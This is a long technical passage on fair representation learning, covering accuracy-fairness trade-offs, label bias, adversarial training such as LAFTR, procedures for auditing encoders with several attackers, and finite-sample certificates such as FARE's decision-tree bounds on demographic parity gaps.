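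Pouget and colleagues tested how often encoders discard information that later tasks need. They trained five methods on one label per dataset, then fitted heads for four other labels. On the health records, the training label was the Charlson Index, and the other labels agreed with it for 50 to 70 percent of patients. All five methods did reasonably well on closely related labels and much worse on weakly related ones. One of the methods, FARE, reached a reasonable balance of accuracy and fairness when trained directly on the difficult labels, which shows that the records contained the information and the encoders had dropped it.

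Some heads on weakly related health labels had larger parity gaps than models trained on the raw records. This could not have happened if the representation's TV were small enough, so low unfairness on the training task cannot replace a bound on TV.

One remedy is to train an encoder to reconstruct the whole record. This improved FARE on the weakly related labels but made it worse on the closely related ones. It also needed many more cells, and FARE generally cannot compute its guarantee with more than 200.

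### Between a constant and the raw records

A constant Z has a TV of zero, but every head that uses it must treat everybody alike. If the two groups have base rates of 0.30 and 0.10, rejecting everybody gives error rates that sum to 0.40, twice the minimum under exact parity. At the other extreme, releasing the raw records keeps all the useful information but also all the information about S.

Producers usually move between these extremes by changing the weights in a training objective. Pouget and colleagues write the general form as

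loss = λ_f × (unfairness) + λ_r × (information lost from the record) + λ_y × (error on a known label)

Many methods set λ_r to zero, which encourages the encoder to discard information that isn't needed to predict the known label. The producer trains an encoder at each of many settings and keeps the *Pareto front*, the encoders that no other encoder beats on both fairness and accuracy. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) follows this procedure for the prototype method of Zemel and colleagues, with weights from 0.01 to 1.0 and most settings at the fairer end.

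Someone still has to choose a point on the accuracy-fairness front. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) suggest in *ABCFair* fixing the largest acceptable violation and then choosing the most accurate method that stays within it. The guarantee covers all heads only if that limit applies to an upper bound on TV rather than to a sample head's gap.

The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the method. In one of Defrance and colleagues' census tasks, an ordinary model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 81.2 percent of the time. With the prototype method, this fell to 63.0 percent when they took combinations of protected attributes into account. *Utility Fairness Trade Offs and How to Find Them* (2024) estimates the best achievable trade-off from data and finds that most current methods fall far short of it. A large drop in accuracy may therefore be due more to the encoder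 than to the fairness requirement. The accuracy of encoders that come with certificates is discussed alongside the certificates.

### The case against removing information

When a hospital screens for a disease, it wants good predictions for every group, not necessarily equal rates of positive predictions. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, argue that fair representations cannot serve this aim when the encoder is trained and used on the same population.

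They divide the record into task features, which the underlying condition produces, and group features, which S produces. In a photograph of a skin lesion, the lesion itself is a task feature and the surrounding pigmentation is a group feature. They call a population unbiased if group features add nothing to the prediction of Y once the task features are known. Then they define two goals for a representation that is independent of S:

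- It is *effective* if it removes information about S that ordinary training would have kept.
- It is *harmless* if, where people use it, it contains as much information about Y as the full record.

Their proposition is that no fair representation can be both effective and harmless if the populations in training and in use are the same. Effectiveness requires group features to help predict Y in training, since otherwise a well-trained ordinary model would have ignored them. Harmlessness requires that these features not help in use, so the two requirements contradict each other when the populations are the same.

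The proof assumes that a representation independent of S ignores group features, which is not always true. In the earlier example, Y matches a coin toss for younger patients and is its opposite for older ones. If the record contains both the coin toss and the age group, an encoder can combine them to output Y itself. This representation is independent of age and predicts Y perfectly, although an ordinary encoder might also keep age.

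The practical conclusion still holds despite this exception, for the same reason that mistrust can reduce accuracy. Any head g on Z = f(X) is also a model on the raw records, g(f(X)), so a consumer who has the records can predict at least as well for each group. Removing information about S may leave the best achievable accuracy unchanged, but it cannot raise it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that removing this information could still help in practice if the ordinary model has too little data or fits poorly, but they doubt that this matters much for large modern models.

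They tested the argument on five sets of medical images of chests (X-rays), skin and eyes. Pairing the sets with different protected attributes gave eleven combinations and 660 training runs. When the training and test images came from the same population, adversarial removal of S left accuracy about the same or lower for both groups in every combination.

Removal might do better when the training data contain a bias that will be absent in use. Jones and colleagues propose two hypotheses: the benefit depends on how the bias arose, and it depends on *subgroup separability*, the ease with which a model can tell the groups apart from the images. To test them, they damaged the training data for one group in three ways and kept the test data unaltered:

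| Change to half of the group's positive cases | Result of removing S, compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Blurred the images | Better accuracy for the damaged group when separability was high |
| Dropped them from the data | Little benefit |
| Relabelled them as negative | Little benefit |

When separability was low, removal substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. The results support both hypotheses, but the biases were artificial, and real ones may be harder to isolate. The experiments also treated the original datasets as unbiased.

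### When the labels are the problem

Both the lower bound and the critique count errors against recorded labels. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2019) instead assumes that an unbiased true label exists but nobody observes it, and that a possibly biased decision-maker produced the recorded one.

Suppose that 30 percent of each age group needs a hospital bed, but doctors admit only a third of the older patients who need one. The recorded base rates are then 0.30 and 0.10. Consider three heads that all treat younger patients correctly:

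| Older patients whom the head accepts | Parity gap | Error against the record | Error against actual need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 30% who need a bed | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| The 10% whom doctors admitted | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| The 10% admitted, and another 20% who need no bed | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Measured against the recorded labels, the fair and correct head in the top row appears to lose exactly as much accuracy as Zhao and Gordon's bound requires, but this loss comes entirely from errors in the labels. The head in the bottom row has the same gap and the same recorded error, yet it does worse than copying the doctors. Parity corrects how many older patients get a place, but it doesn't identify which of them should get one.

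The evidence is mixed on whether fairness methods find the right people. Defrance and colleagues used data on 856 students, training models on people's guesses about school results and using the actual results as a less biased test. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the actual results, and the methods that had looked best on the guesses did worse on the actual results. By contrast, when Jones and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels in the medical images, removing S did little to correct for it. An argument that the labels are biased therefore needs evidence about those particular labels, such as a small sample with better ones.

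Parity can also be an aim in its own right. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) discusses what seems the most natural premise here, that parity is required exactly when unjust social disparities or measurement errors cause the differences between groups. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) reports the objection that injustice alone is not enough to justify parity, because enforcing it may harm the group it is meant to help. For example, a bank that equalises lending by approving people who cannot repay leaves them in debt. Another reason for parity is legal. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* notes that legal systems in several countries recognise disparate impact.

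The performance argument holds only if the recorded label is the right target, the population stays the same, and accuracy within each group matters more than equal rates. A defender of parity who doubts the labels has to show that equal rates bring decisions closer to the truth. One who relies on law or justice can accept both the labels and Zhao and Gordon's bound, but has to explain why equal rates are worth the errors, some of which may affect the protected group.

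## Training the encoder and auditing the result

A producer who has settled on a criterion, a distance and an acceptable loss of accuracy still has to find an encoder that meets them. Many producers would try adversarial training. Madras and colleagues call their version LAFTR, for Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations. It trains four neural networks together:

- The encoder f turns a record X into a representation Z.
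- The task head g predicts a label Y from Z, as an indifferent consumer would.
- The *decoder* k tries to rebuild X from Z and S. Since the decoder receives S separately, Z doesn't have to contain S for the reconstruction to be accurate.
- The adversary h guesses S from Z, as an adversarial consumer would.

The combined loss is

L = α × (task head's error) + β × (reconstruction error) + γ × (adversary's score)

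For demographic parity, the adversary's score is 2 × BA(h) − 1, the quantity from the proof of the bound. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y, and its score is the sum of the results for the two labels. Training adjusts the encoder, task head and decoder to minimize L, and the adversary to maximize its score. The producer sets the weights α, β and γ, and keeps only the encoder after training.

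### Alternating updates

Neural networks learn by *gradient steps*, small changes to their parameters in the direction that lowers or raises the loss fastest. LAFTR takes 64 people at a time and repeats two steps:

1. With the adversary fixed, the encoder, task head and decoder take a step that lowers L.
2. With those three networks fixed, the adversary takes a step that raises its score.

A yes-or-no guess gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the guess the same. So during training the adversary outputs a number between 0 and 1, which works like the lotteries in the proof.

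*Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) merges the two steps with *gradient reversal*. A layer passes Z to the adversary unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on its way back to the encoder. The same backward pass therefore trains the adversary to predict S and the encoder to make S harder to predict.

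The encoder and adversary updates often fail to settle. Suppose Z is a single number and older patients have slightly higher values, so the adversary predicts "70 or over" for high values. While that rule is fixed, the encoder can make it fail by giving older patients low values. The groups are still just as separable, so the adversary reverses its rule, the encoder moves the older patients back, and the cycle repeats.

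*Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti, 2021) describes this rotation as a known weakness of the method. It forces producers to use very small steps, and training can still stop at a point that is not a solution. The paper's method replaces the adversary and task head with kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of least squares whose best fit has an exact formula. The encoder then always trains against the best adversary of that kind, and training converges three to five times faster. But that adversary is the best only among kernel regressions with a particular kernel and penalty, and other models may still recover more information about the sensitive attribute.

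### What the adversary sees and how to score it

LAFTR's adversary takes Z itself as input. An adversary that received only the task head's predictions could detect only that head's gap, so training against it would amount to adding this gap to the loss.

The score also matters. Many adversarial methods train the adversary with *cross-entropy*, which penalises it according to how little probability it gave to each person's true group. Madras and colleagues show how this can mislead when one group is small. In their example, Z is 0 or 1, and the population divides as follows:

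| | S = 0 | S = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 92% | 3% |
| Z = 1 | 3% | 2% |

The adversary with the lowest cross-entropy gives group 1 a probability of 3 percent when Z = 0 and 40 percent when Z = 1. Both are below one half, so it predicts group 0 for everybody and scores zero. LAFTR averages the adversary's errors within each group before adding them, which gives the groups equal weight. The best adversary under this score predicts group 1 whenever Z = 1. It correctly classifies 97 percent of group 0 and 40 percent of group 1, and scores 0.37. A consumer who accepted everyone with Z = 1 would produce the same gap of 0.37 between the groups' acceptance rates.

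The cross-entropy adversary did learn the difference, since its probabilities of 3 percent and 40 percent are far apart. Both are below one half, so a cut-off there discards the difference. An auditor can recover it by comparing each probability with group 1's overall share, here 5 percent, or by giving the groups equal weight in training. Madras and colleagues concede that their own score can be hard to optimise with gradients.

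Beutel and colleagues studied the same imbalance by varying the adversary's training data. In their census data, 67 percent of people were men. Training the adversary on equal numbers of men and women reduced the fairness gaps more than training it on the original mix. The results also varied less between runs, but accuracy fell more. Even 500 examples with a known gender had a clear effect in most cases. But they measured only the head trained alongside the encoder, so the experiment doesn't show that 500 examples would make other heads' predictions fairer.

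### Training without an adversary

Some methods penalise a statistical measure of dependence and need no adversary. Gupta and colleagues penalise the mutual information between Z and S, which equals I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S). Their encoder gives each person a bell curve and draws Z from it, and they bound the two terms as follows:

- A *variational* bound limits I(Z; X) from above. It measures how far each person's bell curve lies from one standard bell curve that is the same for everybody.
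- A *contrastive* bound limits I(Z; X | S) from below. A model receives one record and several representations from the same group, and learns to pick out the one that belongs to the record. The better it does, the more Z must reveal about X beyond group membership.

Subtracting the second bound from the first gives an upper bound on I(Z; S). An adversary trained with cross-entropy gives a lower bound, and reducing a lower bound need not reduce I(Z; S) itself. In practice, Gupta and colleagues give the contrastive term a weight of 2 because it works better. The penalty is then no longer an upper bound on I(Z; S), so a producer who wants the upper bound has to compute it separately with a weight of 1.

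### Ten new tasks

For the Heritage Health experiment, Madras and colleagues set α to 0 and β and γ to 1, so the encoder learned to reconstruct records instead of predicting a label. They explain that without the reconstruction term, adversarial training would remove everything irrelevant to the training label. They then froze the encoder and trained a separate one-hidden-layer network for each of the ten claim types, using patients the encoder had not seen.

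LAFTR had the smallest equalized odds gap on seven of the ten tasks and the smallest average gap. The table gives the average gap and the accuracy of a separate network that guessed patients' age group from each representation. Always guessing "under 70" would have been right about 74 percent of the time.

| Input to the new heads | Average equalized odds gap | Accuracy of the age guesser |
|---|---|---|
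| Raw records | 0.261 | not measured |
| Representation from an ordinary network | 0.244 | 0.787 |
| Representation from a network with a fairness penalty on its predictions | 0.232 | 0.784 |
| Representation trained against an adversary that saw only predictions and labels | 0.249 | about 0.787 |
| LAFTR | 0.158 | 0.761 |

The methods that controlled only the original predictions did little to improve fairness on the new tasks, which supports giving the adversary the representation Z. But on METAB3, one category of claims, LAFTR's gap was 0.439, slightly larger than the 0.436 gap for the network with a fairness penalty. The theorem did not cover these tasks because the encoder was trained with a different label.

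The age guesser's accuracy is also less reassuring than it looks, because guessers with the same accuracy can have very different scores. A guesser that is right 76.1 percent of the time may correctly classify every younger patient and 8 percent of the older ones, for a score of about 0.08, or every older patient and 68 percent of the younger ones, for a score of about 0.68.

### Why a failed attack proves little

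The bound on every head holds only for the optimal adversary, so a trained adversary's score is just a lower bound on the worst head's gap. If the score is near zero, Z may contain little information about S, or the adversary may have failed to detect information that is there. Both outcomes lower the encoder's loss equally, so minimizing that loss does not ensure that the information is removed.

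Suppose an encoder assigns younger patients the even numbers from 0 to 98, all equally often, and older patients the odd numbers from 1 to 99. An adversary that can only apply a threshold finds a gap of at most 0.02, because any threshold splits the two groups in almost the same proportions. A producer who trusted this adversary would promise a gap of at most 0.02. But a head that accepts only even numbers accepts every younger patient and no older one, so its gap is 1.

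A more flexible adversary would find this pattern, but it also needs enough training. Gupta and colleagues note that most methods give the adversary only one or a few gradient steps before the encoder changes again. The adversary therefore has to keep adjusting to a new representation, while a consumer can train on the finished one for as long as necessary.

### What later models recovered

Gitiaux and Rangwala measured how far a training adversary can fall short. They used two artificial datasets. Swiss Roll consists of two rolled-up sheets of points, one for each group, with one sheet slightly shifted. DSprites contains simple images of hearts, squares and ellipses, with shape as the protected attribute. They trained encoders against an adversary with seven hidden layers, froze them, and trained a new network to predict the protected attribute from fresh representations. These are the median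 gaps over 100 simulations:

| Dataset | Adversary's training score | Gap reported by the adversary | Gap of the later head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Roll | Cross-entropy | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Swiss Roll | Averaged within groups, as in LAFTR | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| DSprites | Cross-entropy | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| DSprites | Averaged within groups, as in LAFTR | 0.06 | 0.39 |

Averaging within groups did not solve the problem. A producer who had promised 0.05 on Swiss Roll would have been wrong by a factor of about 16. The later head added four new hidden layers on top of the decoder's frozen layers. Those frozen layers had already learned to turn Z back into a record, which probably made the groups easier to separate. Gitiaux and Rangwala's own method, which adds noise to Z, narrowed the difference to about 0.05 on both datasets, but the later head still found more unfairness than the auditor.

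An attack can sometimes succeed with the same architecture as the training adversary. Gupta and colleagues examined two other adversarial methods on census data, and a network of the adversary's design could not predict gender from the representations. They then applied *standard scaling*, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, and the same network predicted gender easily. Scaling adds no information and leaves TV unchanged, but it can make a pattern much easier to learn. If a coordinate is 5.000 for one group and 5.001 for the other, a network starts with almost the same input for everybody, but scaling moves the values far apart. Many consumers scale their inputs routinely, so one could uncover the group difference without looking for it. Building a similar scaling step into the training adversary made little difference.

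How fair and accurate the predictions can be also depends on which model the consumer trains. Gupta and colleagues score each method from 0 to 1 by how much of the range of fairness and accuracy it makes achievable. On the census data, LAFTR scored 0.264 when the consumer used a support vector machine, which looks for the widest margin between classes, and 0.089 when the consumer used a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Their own method scored 0.327 with the support vector machine and 0.303 with the random forest. Some LAFTR encoders looked fair under simple models but unfair under more flexible ones.

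A simpler model can also recover information about hidden attributes that the training adversary missed. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained an encoder to predict the age of mice from gene activity while hiding attributes such as sex and tissue. To make the adversary strong, they gave it five steps for each round of encoder updates. Its loss rose and then levelled off during training, as it would if the encoder had hidden the attributes. But a logistic regression fitted afterwards still recovered considerable information about them, although mostly less as the adversarial penalty grew. Paul and colleagues note that Elazar and Goldberg had reported the same problem. They suggest that the adversary may have had too little capacity, or that the attributes were related to age. Capacity is unlikely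 to be the whole explanation, since logistic regression is much simpler than their adversary.

Representations trained without an adversary need the same scrutiny. In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) divide a representation into a part for prediction and a part that collects information about S, using a kernel measure of dependence to separate them. They tested the prediction part with logistic regression and with a network of two hidden layers. When the task was to recognise wavy hair in photographs, logistic regression predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 64.4 percent, and the network reached 94.8 percent. The first result implies that some head has a parity gap of at least 0.29, and the second raises that bound to 0.90. The head trained to predict wavy hair had a gap of 0.27, so testing it alone would not have revealed how large the gap could be for other heads.

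On census data the two figures were 60.5 and 78.5 percent. The network's 78.5 percent was only slightly below the 79.1 percent it reached on an ordinary representation. It reached 80.1 percent on a representation from an adversarial method. Shkabrii and colleagues do not claim to remove S completely, and their theorem covers only linear heads.

Some methods fail even the easiest test. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examines SFID, which replaces the coordinates of an image representation that seem to carry the most information about a protected attribute. After SFID replaced 100 of 512 coordinates, the accuracy of logistic regression at predicting race, gender or age fell by less than 1 percent, because the information was spread over many more coordinates than SFID replaced.

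Published audits still often rely on a single kind of attacker. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* reports an AUC of 0.542 for predicting the protected attribute from a model trained with gradient reversal. AUC measures ranking accuracy, and 0.5 is chance, so the paper interprets this result as approaching random guessing. It calls the attackers linear but names XGBoost, which normally builds decision trees, as the model. Either way, the result covers only one kind of attacker, and the experiments above show how much more another kind might find.

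### How to run an audit

A producer or regulator can avoid most of these errors with the following procedure:

1. **Freeze the encoder.** This includes any step that scales, rounds or adds noise to its output. Discard the training adversary and start new ones from scratch.

2. **Use fresh data.** Take people who played no part in training the encoder and divide them into three sets: one for fitting attackers, one for choosing the best attacker and one for measuring it. Choosing and measuring on the same people would exaggerate the result, because the winner among many attackers is partly lucky.

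3. **Try several model families.** Logistic regression, random forests, boosted trees, nearest neighbours, and both shallow and deep networks find different patterns. If the encoder was trained with a decoder, include an attacker built on the decoder's layers. Give the groups equal weight, and train each attacker until it stops improving. *FairNVT* (2026) reports that attackers with more hidden layers recovered more of the protected attribute from the same representation.

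4. **Change the form of Z.** Repeat the attacks after standard scaling and other reversible transformations. If the encoder adds random noise and a consumer could obtain several draws for the same person, average them first, since averaging cancels noise. *FairNVT* includes attackers that average 5 and 50 draws of the noisy part of its representation.

5. **Match the attack to the promise.** For demographic parity, guess S from Z in the whole population. For equalized odds, do it separately among people with each label. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* defines a fair representation as one that is independent of S given Y, but its attackers guess S without using Y, so they test a different condition. With more than two groups, attack every pair.

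6. **Check that the attackers work.** Run them on the raw records or on an ordinary representation as well. If they can't find S there, their failure on Z means very little.

7. **Report the largest gap as a lower bound.** Convert the best attacker's balanced accuracy with 2 × BA − 1, and include the sampling error.

Suppose the insurer's best attacker scores 0.12 on a final set of 1,000 younger and 1,000 older patients. The standard error is at most 0.022, so with 95 percent confidence some head has a demographic parity gap of at least 0.08. This result would refute a promise that no head's gap exceeds 0.05. A promise of 0.15 could still be true, but the audit can't prove it, however many attackers the insurer tried.

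## Certifying an encoder from a finite sample

To promise a small gap, a producer needs an upper bound on TV. An audit can't provide one, and for some encoders no realistic sample can either.

Suppose the insurer's encoder is *injective*, meaning that different records always get different representations, and that there are a trillion possible records, all equally likely. In one possible population, each record occurs in only one age group, chosen by its own coin toss, so Z determines S and TV is 1. In another, each record is equally common in both age groups, so TV is 0.

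If the insurer samples 20,000 patients from either population, the chance that any record appears twice is about 0.02 percent. Without repeats, both samples are lists of distinct representations with random-looking ages, and no test can tell them apart. A certificate that holds with 95 percent confidence must equal 1 for at least 95 percent of samples from the first population. It therefore also equals 1 for nearly as many samples from the second, where no head has any gap.

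Training an adversary doesn't help. A new patient's representation matches nothing in the sample, so the adversary does about as well as chance. Its score is close to zero in both populations, even though some head has a gap of 1 in the first. A consumer with a similar sample could not find that head either, but one who learned to invert the encoder could recover the original record, perhaps including the date of birth.

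Real records are more orderly than this, since people with similar representations are usually similar in other ways. A producer could estimate TV by assuming this regularity, but the certificate would then depend on an assumption that the producer cannot verify from the sample.

### Limiting the information in Z

Gitiaux and Rangwala studied how much an encoder may reveal about X before certification becomes impossible. They use the *chi-squared information* between X and Z:

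I(X, Z) = E over X of [ ∫ (p(z | X) − p(z))² / p(z) dz ]

Here p(z) is the density of Z in the whole population, and p(z | X) is its density for a person with record X. If an encoder deterministically sorts people into k cells, a person in a cell of probability p contributes 1/p − 1, and the population average, which is the chi-squared information, is k − 1. An injective encoder on continuous records has no limit on the number of cells, so its chi-squared information can be infinite.

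Gitiaux and Rangwala state in the published abstract that a finite sample can certify demographic parity if and only if this information is finite for distributions of the features. The "only if" half uses populations like the first one above. With k equally likely cells and n sampled people, the probability that a new person falls into a cell the sample missed is (1 − 1/k)ⁿ, and in that case the auditor can only guess. For n = 10,000, this probability is 0.99 with a million cells, 0.37 with 10,000 cells and less than 0.0001 with 1,000 cells. Gitiaux and Rangwala prove the "only if" half for encoders without randomness and conjecture it for the others.

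The condition is about the worst possible population, which may be much harder than the real one. One of their examples shows the difference. It has infinitely many cells, and cell i has probability 1/(i(i + 1)), so the chi-squared information is infinite, although the ordinary mutual information is only about 2 nats. They conclude that ordinary mutual information is the wrong measure. They also write that every auditor with a finite sample finds a gap of zero here, which is a mistake. Half of the population is in the first cell, and the cells that a sample of 10,000 people misses hold only about 1 percent of the population, so an auditor would find almost all of the unfairness.

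### Adding noise

Their remedy is to add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of Z, which also makes the Wasserstein distance cover thresholds. The resulting bell curves overlap, so a sampled patient provides evidence about others nearby. The auditor centers a bell curve on each sampled patient's noise-free representation, adds up the curves for each group, and guesses the group whose total is higher at z.

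Let R be the greatest length that a representation can have before the noise. The ratio R/σ is a signal-to-noise ratio. Gitiaux and Rangwala bound the auditor's expected shortfall, the amount by which the worst head's gap exceeds the gap that the auditor finds:

expected shortfall ≤ 2 × exp(R² / 2σ²) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

With a signal-to-noise ratio of 2 and 10,000 people in each group, this is 2 × e² × 0.02, or about 0.30, regardless of the number of coordinates in Z.

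The derivation in their preprint gives a larger constant, which would put the bound at about 1.5 and make it useless. But the stated bound is correct, and comparing every person's bell curve with a single curve centred at zero proves it with a factor of two to spare.

Jovanović and colleagues make two objections to using this result as a certificate. First, the result holds only in expectation, as an average over all the samples a producer might have drawn, so it does not guarantee anything about the particular sample the producer has. Second, it depends on R, and computing R exactly for a neural network is intractable.

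A producer could deal with both problems. Capping the length of every representation at a fixed value before adding the noise makes R known in advance. Because each person has only a small effect on the estimated distance, a standard concentration inequality turns the average bound into one that holds with 95 percent confidence, though it is looser by about 0.02 for groups of 10,000.

The exponential is harder to avoid. At a ratio of 3, keeping the bound at 0.30 takes about 1.5 million people in each group. Even at a ratio of 2, the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation half as large as the longest representation, so the representation can carry little detail. In the Swiss Roll experiment, the encoder with noise had a reconstruction error of 1.19, compared with 0.09 and 0.02 for the two adversarial encoders. On the DSprites images, all three had an error of 0.01. On the census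 data, the noise made the trade-off between accuracy and parity worse at small gaps and better at larger ones.

Gitiaux and Rangwala's auditor reported gaps of 0.08 for Swiss Roll and 0.14 for DSprites. Gitiaux and Rangwala did not add the theoretical allowance to these gaps, and later prediction heads had larger gaps on both datasets.

### Counting the heads

An encoder with few cells allows a much simpler certificate. With k cells, there are 2ᵏ deterministic yes-or-no heads, one for each set of cells, and a producer can allow for sampling error in all of them at once.

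Take n fresh people from each group and let d be the allowed probability that the certificate is wrong.

1. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the error for one set. The probability that a group's true share in the set exceeds its share in the sample by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²).
2. The *union bound* says that the probability of any failure is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. For 2ᵏ sets, that sum is 2ᵏ × exp(−2nt²).
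3. Setting this equal to d/2, so that each group uses half of the allowance, gives t = √( (k ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n) ).
4. An underestimate for one set is an overestimate for its complement, which is also on the list, so the same t covers errors in both directions.

With probability at least 1 − d, every head's true gap is therefore at most its gap in the sample plus 2t, which gives

TV ≤ measured TV + 2 × √( (k ln 2 + ln(2/d)) / (2n) )

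For d = 0.05, the amount to add is:

| Cells | 10,000 people per group | 100,000 people per group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.036 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.121 | 0.038 |
| 1,000 | 0.373 | 0.118 |

If the insurer measures a distance of 0.10 on its four-cell encoder with 10,000 patients per group, it can certify an upper bound of 0.136. This bound also covers prediction heads that make randomized decisions.

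Using many cells also raises the measured distance itself. With 1,000 equally likely cells and 10,000 people per group, chance differences alone produce a measured TV of about 0.18 when the true value is zero. The certificate would then be about 0.55, even though the representation contains no information about S.

The argument holds only if the producer fixes the cells before looking at the sample. An encoder trained on that sample could have cells that happen to balance the groups there but not elsewhere.

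### What a practical certificate needs

FARE, short for Fairness with Restricted Encoders, also relies on a limited number of cells. Jovanović and colleagues start from five requirements for a certificate and use them to explain why earlier guarantees fall short:

1. It holds with high probability for the sample the producer actually has. The noise bound above is an average over samples.
2. It holds for a finite sample. Madras and colleagues and McNamara and colleagues only approximate the optimal adversary's score, without bounding the error.
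3. It makes no assumptions about the population. One earlier method uses reversible encoders, which let a producer calculate the density of Z from the density of X, but the producer then has to know the density of X.
4. It covers every kind of head. Guarantees for kernel models or for heads with limited slopes leave out consumers who use something else.
5. Someone has computed it on real data and obtained a value below 1.

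The fifth is easy to overlook. A correct formula has no practical use if every realistic encoder gets a certificate of 1.

### A decision tree as the encoder

FARE's encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions such as "Does the patient have at most 12 prescriptions?" Everyone who reaches the same *leaf*, or end point, gets the same representation, which consists of the median of each numerical feature and the most common value of each categorical feature among the training records in that leaf. The consumer therefore receives what looks like an ordinary record but takes at most k different values.

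A normal classification tree chooses each question to make the labels in the resulting leaves as uniform as possible. The usual measure is *Gini impurity*, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of positive labels. It is zero when everyone in the leaf has the same label and 0.5 when the labels are evenly split. FARE chooses questions that minimise

(1 − γ) × Gini(Y) + γ × (0.5 − Gini(S))

averaged over the leaves according to their size. The second term penalises leaves that separate the protected groups, and γ sets its weight. Suppose γ = 0.5 and 90 percent of the people in a leaf have a positive label. The leaf scores 0.09 if half of them are 70 or over, and 0.25 if 90 percent are.

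Jovanović and colleagues describe the second term as pushing each leaf towards an even split of the groups. An even split in every leaf is impossible when the groups differ in size, but the criterion still works. The average of Gini(S) over the leaves is at most its value for the whole population, and it reaches that value only when every leaf has the same mix of groups as the population, which is exactly when the TV is zero.

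For a categorical feature, FARE orders the categories and splits the list at one point, because isolating one category at a time would create many small leaves. It tries several orders, some based only on how often each category has a positive label and others also on its mix of groups.

### From the tree to a certificate

The certificate starts from the optimal adversary's balanced accuracy, which FARE writes as a sum over cells:

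BA(h*) = Σ pᵢ × max( qᵢ(0) / (2q(0)), qᵢ(1) / (2q(1)) )

Here pᵢ is the share of the population in cell i, q(0) and q(1) are the two groups' shares of the population, and qᵢ(0) and qᵢ(1) are their shares within cell i. In the insurer's four-cell example, with 80 percent of patients under 70, the terms are 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, which add up to 0.55, as before.

The producer doesn't know any of these shares exactly. Three lemmas bound them one after another, each with its own allowance for error and its own part of the data:

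1. **The group shares.** The producer counts the members of each group in the training data and computes a *Clopper–Pearson interval*, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. This gives upper limits on 1/(2q(0)) and 1/(2q(1)). Using the training data is safe here because the size of each group doesn't depend on the encoder. The allowed error is 0.005.
2. **The mix within each cell.** On validation data that played no part in training the tree, the producer computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the groups' shares in every cell. Combined with the first step, this gives an upper limit tᵢ on the maximum in the formula. The k cells share an allowed error of 0.04.
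3. **The average over cells.** On a third set of people, the test data, the producer averages the limits tᵢ over the cells into which these people fall. Hoeffding's inequality adds (b − a) × √( ln(1/0.005) / (2n) ), where a and b are the smallest and largest of the limits. The allowed error is 0.005.

The result is S*, and the certificate is T* = 2S* − 1. The three allowances add up to 0.05, so by the union bound T* is an upper limit on every head's demographic parity gap with 95 percent confidence. The third step needs a fresh set because the limits tᵢ must be fixed before the averaging begins. This set needs only each person's cell, not their group membership.

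The second step usually loosens the certificate most. Suppose the groups are equally large and there are 100 cells, each containing 100 validation records, half from each group. The upper limit on a group's share is then about 0.68 in every cell, so the certificate is about 0.35 even though the sample shows no difference between the groups. With 1,000 records in each cell, the limit falls to 0.556 and the certificate to 0.11.

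Counting heads gives a tighter bound in this example. The measured TV is zero, so the simpler formula gives 0.17 for the smaller sample and 0.05 for the larger one. FARE's procedure allows for a separate error in every cell, as if all the errors could be large in the harmful direction at once. A producer can use either method on the same tree, but has to choose one before seeing the results or split the allowed failure probability between them.

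The procedure works for any encoder with a limited number of cells. Jovanović and colleagues also applied it to *k-means clustering*, which puts similar records together without regard to S. The certificates were valid but much worse than the tree's, because the clusters separated the protected groups. For equalized odds, the producer runs the procedure within each label and halves the allowed error. With several protected groups, the producer runs it on each pair and divides the allowed error by the number of pairs.

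### How tight the certificates are

The main experiments used census data on income, with sex as the protected attribute, and the Heritage Health records, with age split at 60. The following results are for predicting whether a Californian earns more than $50,000. The "fair" setting puts nearly all the weight on group balance, requires at least 1,000 people in a leaf and keeps half of the training data for validation. The "accurate" setting puts most of the weight on the label, allows leaves of 10 people and keeps a tenth of the training data for validation.

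| Maximum cells | Fair: accuracy | Gap | Certificate | Accurate: accuracy | Gap | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 77.3% | 0.007 | 0.041 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 20 | 77.4% | 0.008 | 0.072 | 81.0% | 0.062 | 0.229 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

In the accurate setting, going from 3 to 50 cells lowered the measured head's gap but more than doubled the certificate. Part of the increase may be real, since more cells allow other heads to separate the groups better. The rest comes from having fewer people in each cell.

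Lowering the certificate from 0.30 to 0.08 therefore reduced accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. Across the main experiments, FARE's most accurate encoders were at most 1.5 points less accurate than a model trained on the raw records. Using two years of national census data instead of one hardly changed this difference. Training FARE on the Californian data took about three seconds, compared with 19 minutes to nearly an hour for the four other methods that Jovanović and colleagues timed.

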